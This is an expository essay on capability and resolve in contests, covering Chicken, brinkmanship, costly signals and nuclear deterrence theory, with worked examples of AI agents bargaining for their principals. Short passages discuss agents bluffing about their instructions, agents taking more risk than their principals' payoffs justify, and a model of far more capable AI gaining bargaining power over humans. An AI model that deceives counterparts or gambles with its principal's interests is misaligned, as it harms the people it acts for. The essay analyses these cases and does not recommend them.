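# Resolve and capability in contests between AI agents of unequal power

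## What capability and resolve mean in a contest

In a contest, two parties want something that they cannot both have in full. Who gets it may depend on *capability*, meaning what a party can do in the contest, or on *resolve*, meaning how much risk or loss a party will accept rather than give way. A weak party sometimes prevails over a strong one because the strong one has less reason to run the risk. Scholars of nuclear crises studied this problem throughout the Cold War, and economists and biologists have studied similar problems in bargaining and in fights between animals. The problem now also arises for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that act on behalf of a *principal* (the person, firm or state they work for).

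Two such agents, one working for a large retailer and the other for a small laboratory, want the one free overnight slot on a shared computing cluster. Each can insist on the slot or yield. If one insists and the other yields, the first gets a slot worth 10 (thousand dollars, say) and the other gets nothing. If both yield, the scheduler splits the night and each gets 5. If both insist, they flood the scheduler with requests until one agent gets through. The winner gets the slot, while the loser has used up its computing budget and loses its account for a month, at a total cost of 30.

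Researchers already study settings close to this invented example. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes five service agents that request computing power from one server. When their combined requests pass a threshold, a throttling rule cuts every agent's allocation.

Game theorists call the contest over the slot *Chicken*, after two drivers who race toward each other to see who swerves. Biologists call it *Hawk–Dove*. In general form there is a prize V, a fight costs the loser C, and two yielders split V. Between sides of equal strength, one side's average payoffs are these:

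| | The other yields | The other insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Insist** | V = 10 | (V − C)/2 = −10 |
| **Yield** | V/2 = 5 | 0 |

As long as C is larger than V, each side does best to yield if its opponent insists and to insist if its opponent yields. The game therefore has two equally stable outcomes, one in which the retailer gets the slot and one in which the laboratory does. Capability and resolve are the main factors that might determine which outcome occurs, since nothing in the table does.

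### Three meanings of capability

The most obvious meaning of capability is the power to win a fight. Suppose the retailer's agent can send requests faster and would win a clash four times in five. A clash is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 to the retailer on average, which is better than the 0 it gets by yielding, so its agent should insist whatever the laboratory's agent does. The laboratory's agent would average −22 in a clash, so it should yield. Fighting power alone decides this contest, but only because the advantage is large. With these payoffs, the retailer's agent must win more than three clashes in four (in general, a share greater than C/(V + C)). If it wins only 70 percent, the retailer loses 2 per clash on average, so both agents would rather yield than clash, and the contest is Chicken again.

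The power to limit one's own losses is different from the power to win. Suppose the retailer's agent has no advantage in a fight, but the retailer keeps a standby contract with another provider, which reduces the loss from a defeat from 30 to 8. An even fight is now worth (10 − 8)/2 = 1 to the retailer's agent. It can insist because losing would do much less harm, even though it is no more likely to win.

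An agent that is skilled at bargaining might also talk its opponent into yielding, or into giving up more than half the night, with every number in the table unchanged. Formal theory mostly sets this skill aside. According to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), economists long held that the division of a surplus (the total gain from an agreement) depended on a vague "bargaining ability", until the mathematician John Nash assumed two sides of equal skill and derived the division from their preferences alone. That simplification was sensible for theory, but it suits AI agents poorly because their negotiating skill varies a good deal from model to model.

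*Subjective and objective components of resource value additively increase aggression*, a study of contests between parasitoid insects, makes a similar distinction between an animal's ability to take and hold a resource and the value of that resource to the animal. This ability includes physical strength, positional advantage and prior ownership. Two contestants may value the same resource differently.

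### What resolve is, and what people mistake for it

Suppose now that a flood of requests might also bring down the whole cluster, in which case the retailer and the laboratory would each lose 100. Each further minute of insisting makes a crash more likely. How long should each agent keep going?

In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) defined a state's resolve in situations of this kind as the largest risk of disaster the state will run to prevail. Expressed as a probability, this is the party's *risk limit*. It equals how much better winning is for the party than giving way, divided by how much better winning is than disaster.

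A party's *stakes* are the difference in value to it between winning and giving way. If the laboratory has a grant deadline in the morning, the slot may be worth 40 to it and only 10 to the retailer. Higher stakes raise resolve, other things being equal, but a party with higher stakes can still have less resolve. If an outage would also cost the laboratory its only grant, a loss of 1,000, its risk limit falls to about 4 percent, below the retailer's 9 percent, even though its stakes are four times as high.

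In Powell's model, resolve depends only on payoffs. Psychologically minded scholars add temperament. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer, in a talk that the US defense research program SMA summarized as *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), divided resolve into features of the situation and characteristics of the actor, so two parties with identical stakes could hold out for different lengths of time. The actor's characteristics matter more for AI agents than for states, because someone can write them into an agent.

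*Patience* is willingness to accept losses from delay. Economists measure it with a discount factor between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a gain one round from now is worth nine tenths of the same gain now. A patient agent could sit through a hundred rounds of offers and still give in at the first sign of an outage. But Kertzer (2017), in *Resolve, Time, and Risk*, argued that attitudes to time and risk both help explain why some actors persist in a war and others leave early, and tested the idea in experiments on public support for military interventions.

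*Stubbornness* differs from resolve. A resolute agent gives way at some level of risk, but a stubborn one never does, even if its odds worsen or the stakes fall. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) defines a stubborn type as one that always demands a fixed share, accepts any offer at least that large and rejects any smaller one. The type matters because ordinary bargainers in the model imitate it, and two imitators may then each wait for the other to concede, which leaves both worse off.

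*Displayed resolve* is what a party's words and acts suggest about its resolve. An agent that writes "I will not withdraw this claim" has displayed some, but an opponent has to guess whether it will keep the claim in place while the cluster starts to fail. According to SMA's summary, nobody can observe resolve directly or easily find another side's breaking point. In bargaining theory, Binmore and colleagues allow an opponent to dismiss a "final offer" as bombast unless the party making the threat would gain by carrying it out.

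Capability and resolve are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. The retailer's standby contract is a capability, but it also raises the retailer's risk limit by making the disaster less harmful. In *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, Kenkel and Schram (2024) treat a defender's willingness to risk war as depending on its capabilities, political motives and general hawkishness. They then ask whether the more resolved side always takes more risk.

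In the first example, called a contest of nerves, a defender answers a challenge with either a mild move or a strong one. The mild move carries a 5 percent risk of war and secures 0.4 of the disputed asset. The strong move carries a 20 percent risk and secures 0.75. A defender who would lose 1 from war picks the strong move, and a defender who would lose 2 picks the mild one. In this example, the more resolved defender, who would lose less from war, takes the greater risk.

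In their second example, a contest of capabilities, war is less damaging and the moves themselves reduce the defender's payoff. The mild move takes 0.1 from the more resolved defender and 0.45 from the less resolved one, while the strong move takes 0.4 and 0.5. Here, unlike in the first example, the more resolved defender is content with the mild move and the less resolved one runs the 20 percent risk. An observer who inferred resolve from the risk each defender took would rank them in the wrong order. The reversal depends on the numbers, and Kenkel and Schram say that whether resolve goes with strength at lower levels of conflict varies from case to case. Still, it is a good reason to ask what else a party could have done before calling it resolute.

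### Shared disaster and ordinary bargaining

Holding out raises the chance of a catastrophe for both sides in one kind of contest, while in the other kind it only delays a deal or loses it.

Powell gives two conditions for a contest of the first kind. There must be an outcome that both sides regard as worse than giving in, and each side's efforts to get its way must raise the risk of that outcome without making it certain. *Brinkmanship* is pressing an opponent by raising such a risk, which neither side fully controls. Powell stresses that brinkmanship need not be bold or reckless. A state may be reluctant to raise the risk at every step and still do so because it considers backing down worse.

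Machines already meet people in contests of this sort on the road. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) models two parties approaching a crossing point square by square, each choosing at every turn to go slow or fast. Gains and losses are measured in seconds, and each party weighs the time it saves against the risk of a collision. In the optimal solution, each side becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but the probability that someone has yielded never quite reaches 1. The model assigns both sides the same loss from a crash, but a real pedestrian has much more to lose than a car. The car's advantage is a simple example of the power to limit one's own losses.

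As an example of ordinary bargaining, suppose the retailer and the laboratory could get a discount by booking a larger block of computing time together, and their agents must agree on how to divide the saving. Failing to agree would not be a disaster. Binmore and colleagues describe the standard model, developed by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which the sides take turns proposing a division and lose a little value with every refusal. Rational bargainers who know each other's patience settle at once, and the division depends only on how patient each side is. When offers follow each other quickly, equally patient sides split the saving evenly, and a side that discounts delay at twice the other's rate gets a third.

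A fallback also has different effects in the two settings. In the bargaining model, the option of taking another deal matters only if it is worth more than the share a party would have got by staying at the table, so the retailer's standby contract might not improve its terms at all. But when holding out risks an outage, every dollar of loss the contract prevents raises the retailer's risk limit.

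Bargaining can involve risk without becoming brinkmanship. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) presents a model in which each side chooses how tough to be. Toughness wins a larger share but makes it more likely that the deal collapses and both sides get zero. In the paper's first example, the two sides choose the same toughness, split the surplus evenly when they agree, and fail to agree half the time. The model doesn't meet Powell's first condition, that the shared disaster be worse than surrender, because a side that gave up the entire surplus would also get zero. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky 1986) treats impatience and the risk of breakdown as separate motives for settling. As either motive becomes very small, the outcome approaches a division of the kind Nash proposed. That division is calculated from the sides' attitudes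 to delay when the motive is impatience, and from their attitudes to risk when the motive is the risk of breakdown, so the two divisions can differ.

The distinction limits what a finding can support. In an experiment on who gets the better price in a sale, the worst outcome is no sale, so the results are weak evidence about who backs down when the worst outcome is ruinous. Tests of language models often treat the two situations separately. For example, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) lists Chicken, along with a version in which the collision has a larger penalty, among its "risk games", and alternating offers with a shrinking surplus among its "negotiation games".

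### What changes when the contestants are AI agents

The principal of an AI agent can come close to setting its temperament with a sentence or two of instructions, which a government can't do with its president. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) gave agents short descriptions of their attitude to risk before a task in which they sought rewards and risked attack by simulated predators. The "risky" description has the agent see risk-taking as worthwhile and lean toward the bolder option. The "risk-averse" description, however, calls for the choice with the highest average payoff, an attitude economists would call risk-neutral.

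Training also shapes disposition, so the choice of model affects how readily an agent escalates or concedes. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) includes Chicken among its games to measure this. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety-related scenarios built on classic games, both agents cooperated in 77 percent of Chicken scenarios, compared with 47 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The prospect of mutual catastrophe seems to have restrained the models. Model families differed, but general ability, as standard proxies measure it, had no clear relation to how well the pair did together. General ability is a fourth sense of "capability", and more of it does not by itself make a model more resolute or more yielding.

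Many agents can also be copies of one model. Chicken goes well when a bold player meets a timid one, and ordinary populations contain both. Copies with the same inputs tend to make the same move. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents choose between two simulated servers, one with room for six jobs and the other with room for two. Nine agents still had jobs to finish. In all 24 runs in which copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 knew that the larger server could recover and saw proof that it had, all nine chose it. Six jobs got done where eight were possible, and any one agent that switched to the idle server would have been certain to succeed. The agents were not trying to make each other back down, so this is evidence about sameness and not about resolve. But if copies that share a habit of insisting play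 Chicken against each other, the same sameness makes them clash every time.

The last difference is that the agent does not bear the loss. If the cluster goes down, the laboratory loses 100 and its agent loses nothing. A party acting for itself has a reason to keep the risk it accepts close to the risk its payoffs justify. When an agent acts for a principal, the risk it accepts is tied to the principal's payoffs only if someone builds in that connection.

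A *bold agent* accepts a lot of risk, but no more than its principal's own payoffs justify. An agent that accepts more than that is a *reckless agent*. In the earlier example, the slot is worth 40 to the laboratory and an outage would lose it 100. Assuming for simplicity that the retailer's agent is certain to yield unless the outage comes first, holding out through a 20 percent risk is worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 12 to the laboratory, against 0 for giving way, so an agent that holds out is bold. At a 40 percent risk, holding out is worth −16, so an agent that does it is reckless even if it gets the slot. The justified risk is lower if the opponent might not yield.

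Suppose the retailer's agent faces the same 20 percent risk, and the laboratory's agent is sure to yield. The retailer's slot is worth only 10, so holding out has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. The retailer's agent would be reckless to hold out, even though it would be behaving just as the laboratory's bold agent did. An observer can't tell boldness from recklessness without knowing what each principal stands to win and lose.

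## How a weaker side can win a contest of risk

If the prize is V and the loser of a clash loses C, a side that wins with probability x gets xV − (1 − x)C from a fight on average. This beats the 0 it gets by yielding when x exceeds C/(V + C). An opponent that knows it faces a side above this cutoff should yield. In the contest for the computing slot, V was 10 and C was 30, so the retailer's agent had to win more than three in four clashes for strength alone to decide the contest.

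The cutoff changes with the payoffs. In a contest with V = 4 and C = 10, it is 10/14, or about 0.71. With C = 1,000 it is about 0.996, so the stronger side can ignore what its opponent does only if it loses fewer than one fight in 250. A side that wins nine fights in ten can take the prize in the first case, but in the second it is still playing Chicken, and either side may yield. Resolve can therefore decide the contest over a wider range of strengths when fighting is more harmful.

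Within that range, Chicken does not even favor the stronger side. Besides the two equilibria in which one side reliably yields, the game has a third, in which each side insists just often enough to leave the other indifferent between insisting and yielding. With V = 4, C = 10 and a stronger side that wins 60 percent of fights, the weaker side insists 56 percent of the time in this equilibrium and the stronger side only 31 percent. The stronger side expects to lose less in a fight, so the weaker side must insist more often to keep it indifferent. Real contestants may never behave this way, but the result is a reason not to assume that strength below the cutoff must still give an advantage.

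### Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

Chicken gives each side two moves and no way to put pressure on the other. The obvious way to apply pressure is a threat, but a threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would ruin the side that made it. The clearest case is two nuclear states that each have a *secure second strike*, meaning forces that can retaliate after absorbing a first attack. Each can do the other more harm in a war than any prize is worth, but each would be destroyed if it carried out the threat. Powell asks why the two arsenals don't simply cancel out.

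In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) addressed this problem in a chapter called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". He argued that a state that could never credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can credibly start something that might turn into one, such as a crisis or a limited war. An accident or a misread signal could then start a nuclear war that no leader would choose.

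Schelling later pictured two climbers arguing while roped together at the edge of a crevasse, a scene retold in History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*. Neither can plausibly threaten to jump. But one can start dancing closer to the edge, as the article describes in a similar example about a cliff, and then only has to convince the other of a willingness to accept more risk of slipping. A threat to take a 60 percent chance of dragging both people over might be credible even though a threat to do it outright is not. Chance therefore lets a party adjust the size of its threat to match what it has at stake. The method suits the weaker side because a stronger climber on the same rope would fall just as far.

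### The brinkmanship game

Powell modeled Schelling's idea as a game. In the simplest version, the probability that a crisis has gone out of control rises the longer it lasts. At each moment, each side either stays in or quits. If one side quits before the crisis goes out of control, the other wins the prize; otherwise, both suffer disaster. Because the risk only rises, choosing when to quit means choosing how much risk to accept.

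Suppose one side would quit at a cumulative risk of 5 percent and the other at 12 percent. The second side wins if the crisis stays under control, but both sides have by then run a 5 percent risk. Powell compares this to an auction in which the sides bid risk instead of money. The higher bidder gets the prize, but both bidders run the risk set by the lower bid. The loser therefore runs more risk the longer it holds out, whereas the loser of an ordinary auction pays nothing.

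In this model, a crisis that escalates faster is no more dangerous, because the sides care about risk and not about time, so they drop out sooner. Powell credits this result to Barry Nalebuff.

The risk limit follows from three payoffs: w for winning, s for submitting and d for disaster. Consider a side that must hold out through a risk r and will certainly win if disaster doesn't come first. Holding out is worth (1 − r)w + rd on average, and submitting is worth s. Holding out is no worse than submitting as long as r is at most

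R = (w − s)/(w − d).

The numerator is the side's stakes. (Powell's own version of the formula has plus signs, because he enters the last two payoffs as costs.) Here are three parties:

| | w | s | d | Risk limit R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong side** | 10 | −10 | −40 | 20/50 = 0.4 |
| **Weak side, same stakes** | 10 | −10 | −90 | 20/100 = 0.2 |
| **Weak side, triple stakes** | 30 | −30 | −90 | 60/120 = 0.5 |

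The strong side is stronger in that a disaster would hurt it less than half as much as it would hurt the weak side. When both sides care equally about the prize, the strong side's risk limit is therefore twice the weak side's, and it can outlast its opponent. When the weak side cares three times as much about the prize, it outlasts the strong side, even though a disaster would still hurt it more.

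Powell's real-world example of the last row is a small nuclear state whose regime would fall if it gave way to the United States. The regime will usually run more risk to stay in power than the United States will to remove it. He concludes that the spread of nuclear weapons will strongly inhibit American attempts to overthrow such regimes, however much stronger American forces are.

An agent that exceeds its principal's risk limit can leave the principal worse off than submitting at the start, even if the opponent yields. Suppose the weak side in the second row, which has a limit of 0.2, uses an agent that holds out through a risk of 0.3. If the opponent then yields, the principal's average payoff is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 90 = −20, compared with −10 for submitting at the start. If the opponent holds out longer and the agent quits at 0.3, the average is 0.7 × (−10) − 0.3 × 90 = −34.

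A reckless agent can benefit its principal in one situation, when the opponent has a limit below 0.3 and knows in advance that the agent is reckless. The opponent should then give way before any risk builds up, and the principal gets 10 without any risk. The value of recklessness therefore depends heavily on what the opponent believes.

### Why a crisis needs uncertainty, and how a bluff can win

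If both sides knew both risk limits, there would be no crises. The side with the lower limit would see that its opponent could always push further, so it would quit immediately rather than run some risk and quit later anyway. Powell points out that the sides don't need to know the exact limits, as long as both know which of them is more resolute.

A crisis occurs only if each side thinks it has a fair chance of being the more resolute. As the risk rises and neither side backs down, each learns that the other is more resolute than it had thought, until one decides that its chance of winning no longer justifies the danger.

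A side that is unsure of the other's limit stops far short of its own. Powell gives a case where each side thinks the other's limit is as likely to be below 10 percent as above it. A side whose own limit is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent. The limit is the most risk a side would run for certain victory, but in a real contest a little more risk only slightly raises the chance that the other side quits. So we can't conclude that states had little resolve just because they ran small risks.

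Beliefs matter almost as much as resolve. In Powell's equations, a side holds out longer if it is more resolute or if its opponent thinks it is, and it quits sooner if it thinks its opponent is tough. A side can therefore gain by bluffing. In the case above, the side with a limit of 10 percent plans to quit at a risk of about 2.5 percent and has an even chance of outlasting its opponent. Now suppose the opponent overrates it, and puts the midpoint of its guesses about that limit at 31 percent instead of 10. The overrated side should then hold out to about 5 percent, and any opponent with a limit below 31 percent will quit before that. The overrated side's chance of outlasting its opponent rises to three in four, while the risk of disaster it runs rises only from about 1.5 percent to about 1.9 percent.

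The opponent in this example quits at the right point given what it believes. A weak side can thus win either by caring more or by seeming to care more, and it behaves in much the same way in both cases.

Powell also adds two moves before the bidding. The United States first decides whether to intervene against a small nuclear state, and that state then decides whether to resist. Bidding starts only if neither backs down. The tougher the small state seems, the less often the United States intervenes and the more often the small state resists. The danger is low when the small state is probably irresolute, rises as it becomes less clear which side is tougher, and falls again once the small state is plainly tougher. Powell defines a "rogue" state as one that will run unusually high risks. A confrontation can therefore be safer when the small state is clearly a rogue than when this is in doubt,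 though on terms that favor the rogue.

### Does superiority raise resolve?

In the table of risk limits, the strong side's advantage came entirely from a smaller loss in a disaster. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) builds a theory on this kind of advantage. Earlier scholars had asked whether nuclear superiority or the balance of resolve decides crises, but Kroenig argued that superiority helps a state win by increasing its resolve. A state with the larger arsenal can destroy more of its enemy's weapons and expects to suffer less in a war, so it will run a higher risk of one. If the strong side's loss in the table fell from 40 to 20, its risk limit would rise from 0.4 to 0.67. Kroenig supported the theory with data on 52 pairs of states in nuclear crises.

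Powell had already made a similar argument about missile defense. A defense of effectiveness e, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, multiplies the loss from an attack by (1 − e) and so raises the defender's effective resolve. But when the possible loss is huge, a middling defense adds little to it. With w = 10, s = −10 and d = −2,000, the risk limit is about 1 percent. A defense that works half the time raises the limit to 2 percent, one that works nine times in ten to nearly 10 percent, and one that works 99 times in 100 to 67 percent.

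Powell also found that better defenses can make a nuclear attack more likely, a risk that advocates of superiority tend to overlook. A better-protected state pushes harder. Against a determined opponent, this makes it less clear which side has more resolve, and the chance of a nuclear attack rises as the defense improves, until the defense is nearly flawless. The state still does better on average because it gets its way more often, so its leaders can accept the greater risk without overrating the defense or making any other mistake.

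The best-known objection to Kroenig is that nuclear war would be unbearable for both sides, so neither would be more willing to risk it just because it expected slightly less damage. The core reasoning comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that neither side could protect itself in an all-out war, so neither could win. Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues (2019) discussed the dispute in a roundtable on Kroenig's book *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy*. Kroenig had written that in a game of Chicken one might expect the smaller car to swerve first. Negeen Pegahi asked why the driver of the larger car would more readily risk death just to leave a smaller repair bill.

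The formula doesn't support the joke. Making the disaster worse for both sides in proportion does not remove the advantage of the side that would lose less. If the stakes stay at 20 and the two losses rise from 40 and 90 to 4,000 and 9,000, the limits drop to about 0.5 percent and 0.2 percent, so both sides become very cautious. But the strong side's limit, which was exactly twice the weak side's, is now 2.25 times as large, the same as the ratio of the losses. This is because w hardly matters in the denominator when losses are very large, so the limit is roughly the stakes divided by the loss. The objection holds only if the losses are equal, or leaders see them as equal.

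Charles Glaser argued in the roundtable that after tens of nuclear explosions on major cities, and certainly after hundreds, an integrated modern economy might collapse and never recover, so further warheads would add little damage. Even if the damage did differ, he added, leaders might not feel the difference, because destruction on that scale is so hard to grasp. Kroenig answered that millions of people would survive even a very large attack, that officials have a duty to protect them, and that American officials kept worrying about the nuclear balance when the Soviet Union had more than ten thousand warheads. He also asked what constant level of risk states would run once they were past Glaser's threshold. If losses level off at some large but finite amount, the risk each side will accept levels off too, at a small number above zero, and the difference between the sides then depends on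 their stakes.

So the two sides disagree about the shape of the damage curve and about what leaders perceive. A derivation can't settle either question, and Glaser knew of no unclassified study that had measured the damage comprehensively. The disagreement is also narrower than the titles on both sides suggest. Glaser accepts that one warhead is very different from ten, and that superiority should help the United States against a state with a small arsenal. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, reject the case for seeking superiority as a way to make other nuclear powers back down.

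One version of the skeptics' conclusion is consistent with the arithmetic. If each side's limit is roughly its stakes divided by its loss, a side that would lose 20 percent more can make up for it by caring 20 percent more. Leaders can count warheads, but they often have to guess how much an opponent cares, and they could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A modest edge in expected damage would then rarely decide a contest, even though it does raise resolve, while a large edge would. Kroenig's case for superiority is most persuasive where the United States defends allies, because its own stakes there are likely to be lower than its opponent's and a smaller expected loss could make up the difference.

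Even the right measure of loss is open to argument. Pegahi imagined a country of a billion people that expects 34 million casualties and a country of 100 million that expects 33 million. The second country expects slightly fewer casualties, but they would be about ten times as large a share of its population. The formula gives some guidance, because d has to be the loss as the party itself values it, set against the party's own stakes. It is still hard to find out how leaders value such losses.

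### When strength changes the risk itself

In Powell's game, the sides can only decide when to quit. They can't speed the crisis up, slow it down or make it safer. Powell calls this a limitation and notes that a state expecting to win at a given level of fighting would want to reduce the risk of losing control of the crisis.

In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram (2025) lets strength affect the risk. A defender chooses how heavily to arm, a challenger decides whether to challenge, and the defender then gives in or fights. A war may end at any moment in a conventional victory or, by accident, in a nuclear exchange. Evenly matched wars last longer than lopsided ones, which leaves more time for accidents. If an evenly matched war has about a 5 percent chance of ending in a nuclear exchange, Schram's equations give a chance of about 2 percent for a war that one side would win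 nine times in ten.

Unlike in the simpler game, military strength therefore lowers the risk a state runs by fighting. A weaker side that arms itself up to parity makes the war longer and more dangerous for everyone, including itself. Whether this helps it depends on what was keeping the peace. If the challenger stays away because war would do it too much harm, nuclear danger adds to that deterrent and the defender can arm less. If the challenger doubts that the defender would fight at all, the defender must arm more to be believed, because nuclear danger makes it more reluctant to fight. Schram uses the model to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian Revolution of 1956 so fast, when earlier theories predicted restraint. A quick and overwhelming operation left less time for an accident.

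*Threading the Needle* (2025) examines how conventional threats in nuclear crises can balance pressure against danger. Actions that put pressure on an opponent also tend to raise the risk of escalation. The article argues that for a threat to work, the challenger needs a limited conventional option that can succeed militarily without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to respect. A side with such an option can press its opponent at a lower risk, so it has less need for a high limit on the risk it will accept.

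### Power as the cost of breakdown

The weaker side has much worse prospects in a recent model of bargaining between humans and AI. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks whether humans would stay at least as well off as they were before AI when bargaining with far more capable AI systems. The two sides divide one unit of resources, and if they fail to agree, each gets a fallback, which is whatever it would have after a breakdown. For humans this can be worse than life before AI, since they may lose land, energy or materials in the breakdown. Bargaining guarantees each side only its fallback, so humans could accept a peaceful and efficient agreement and still be worse off than if they had never met the AI.

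For an AI that does not care about humans, Mohseni finds two sources of human leverage. One is dependence, the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without human labor and infrastructure. The other is the loss that humans could inflict on the AI in a breakdown, again as a fraction of what the AI can produce. Humans can stay above their old standard of living only if the two fractions together exceed the share of resources they need for it.

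Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive for humans, so that they need only a fifth of them to live as well as before. The AI no longer depends on humans, but they could still inflict a loss of 10 units on it. If the AI can produce 20 units, the loss is half its output, so it would rather leave humans their fifth than face a breakdown. If it can produce 100, the loss is a tenth of its output, so it would rather face the breakdown. Humans can do as much harm in the second case as in the first, but that harm is smaller relative to what the AI has.

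Raw capability does not affect Mohseni's condition as long as dependence and the relative cost of a breakdown stay fixed, because greater capability raises an AI's gains with and without human cooperation in the same proportion. Capability matters by changing what each side would lose if talks failed, much as superiority in Kroenig's theory matters by changing the damage a state expects from war. Mohseni's model assumes, but does not show, that greater capability will free AI from dependence on humans.

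The models differ on how stakes affect the outcome. In the brinkmanship game, a weak side that cares three times as much can outlast a strong one. Mohseni uses a version of the Nash bargaining solution, in which tripling everything humans would gain over a breakdown does not change the division. This model has no rising risk to endure, so caring more gives a side no advantage. Mohseni does include commitment and patience, but only as part of a single number for bargaining power, which he assumes will shift toward the AI as it becomes more capable.

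Humans' one strong move in the model is to halt the transition to more capable, independent AI, and they can make it only for a limited time. While they still can, they will halt the transition whenever they expect a later bargain to leave them worse off than the present one. They may do so even when some later division would have suited both sides better, because the AI can't commit now to offering that division once it no longer has to.

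## When a display of resolve is believed

A side that seems resolute can win a crisis it would otherwise lose, as the overrated side did in Powell's example. Weak sides therefore have a reason to claim resolve, which gives their opponents a reason to doubt them. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) used this problem to help explain why states fight even though war harms both sides. Leaders know their own resolve and may gain by misrepresenting it, but they can't see their opponents' resolve.

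In the contest over the computing slot, suppose the laboratory faces the grant deadline on three nights in ten, and the deadline raises the slot's value to it from 10 to 40. If the retailer's agent insists, a laboratory with a deadline averages 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 30 = 5 from an even clash, so its agent insists too. Without a deadline, the laboratory would average −10, so its agent yields. The laboratory is resolved when it has a deadline and irresolute when it doesn't, but the retailer can't tell which kind it faces.

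Now the laboratory's agent sends a message saying that it has a deadline. If the retailer's agent believed such messages, it would yield, and an irresolute laboratory would have its agent send the same message every night, since it would gain a slot worth 10 and lose nothing. Because the message arrives whether or not there is a deadline, the retailer's agent still has a three in ten chance of facing a resolved opponent after reading it. Insisting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 to the retailer, so its agent ignores the message, and the two agents clash on nights when the deadline is real.

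### Sinking costs and tying hands

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a display of resolve credible. The leader can *sink costs* by paying for something in advance, such as a troop mobilization, or *tie hands* by creating a penalty that applies only if the leader backs down. Fearon's main example of a penalty is *audience costs*, the political damage a leader suffers at home for failing to follow through on a threat.

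To sink costs, the laboratory could publicly give up 15 in prepaid credit before claiming the slot. If the retailer's agent then yields, a resolved laboratory ends up with 40 − 15 = 25, more than the 5 it would get from a clash. An irresolute laboratory would end up with 10 − 15 = −5, less than the 0 it gets by yielding. Only a resolved laboratory gains by sending the signal, so the retailer's agent is right to believe it. Any sacrifice between 10 and 35 would work, but an irresolute laboratory would also be willing to give up 5, so a sacrifice that small would not show resolve.

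The laboratory could instead tie its hands by leaving a deposit of 15 with the cluster's operator, to be forfeited only if its agent withdraws a claim. Even an irresolute laboratory would then rather clash, for an average payoff of −10, than withdraw and lose 15. The deposit creates resolve more than it reveals it, and a retailer with no urgent job should yield to anyone who has made such a deposit.

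The only reason for an irresolute laboratory not to make the deposit is that on some nights the retailer has an urgent job of its own, also worth 40, and the retailer's agent will insist even if the laboratory has made the deposit. If this happens on 60 percent of nights, the deposit is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 to an irresolute laboratory and 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 5 = 19 to a resolved one, so only the resolved laboratory makes it. If it happens on 20 percent of nights, the deposit is worth 6 to the irresolute laboratory, which then makes it too and, one night in five, ends up in a clash it would otherwise have avoided.

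Fearon's own model gives similar results. Leaders never bluff by creating costs with either signal and then backing down when challenged. They do better on average by tying hands, even though this makes war more likely. In the example, with urgent jobs on 20 percent of nights, a resolved laboratory averages 33 with the deposit and 18 with the sacrificed credit.

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states mostly don't follow this advice. Leaders fear being dragged into the wrong war, so they would rather sink costs and keep their freedom to stay out. Reiter notes that even alliance treaties, a standard example of tied hands, contain language that lets the signatories stay out of an ally's war without breaking the treaty. Reiter accepts that at least some ways of tying hands would work, so the argument doesn't refute Fearon's model, but it suggests that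 leaders give more weight to the danger of being locked in than the model's averages do.

Experiments support the basic idea of costly signals. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's two: installment costs, which fall due over time, and reducible costs, which the sender can later offset. All four kinds made signals more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low.

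Messages can still be informative when the sender makes no obvious sacrifice to send them. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* describes a case in which Germany conveyed its position to Russia through private diplomatic channels, even though German leaders staked no reputation at home, made no explicit sacrifice and gave only noncommittal statements. A private warning may harm the sender in a less visible way, since the state that receives it can start looking for other allies.

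An AI agent loses almost nothing by falsely claiming "my instructions forbid me to withdraw." The opponent can't see the prompt, and a principal could show it a stern prompt while running a mild one. A model may also act differently from what it has announced, as later evidence from simulated nuclear crises shows. Sacrificed credit and deposits would make an agent's resolve believable, as they do for people, but only if the principal bears the loss, because a loss that fell only on the agent would not be a penalty.

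### Does past firmness make threats credible?

A party that has stood firm many times might not need a new signal for each contest. Schelling held that a state's commitments depend on each other, so if it abandons one ally, adversaries will doubt its promises to the rest. The idea is still influential. Reiter mentions Republican critics who argue that the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 led to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

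In *The Credibility of Power* (2004), the political scientist Daryl Press tested this view on German decisions in the 1930s. German leaders judged British and French threats by the military balance, not by whether Britain and France had kept earlier commitments. They believed the threats while the balance favored the Allies and dismissed them once it had shifted toward Germany. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Press concludes that leaders in high-stakes crises judge a threat by the power behind it and the interests it serves. The early Cold War fits this account. Between 1958 and 1962 the Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and backed down, yet its threats became more credible to American and British officials, who worried constantly about their own reputations.

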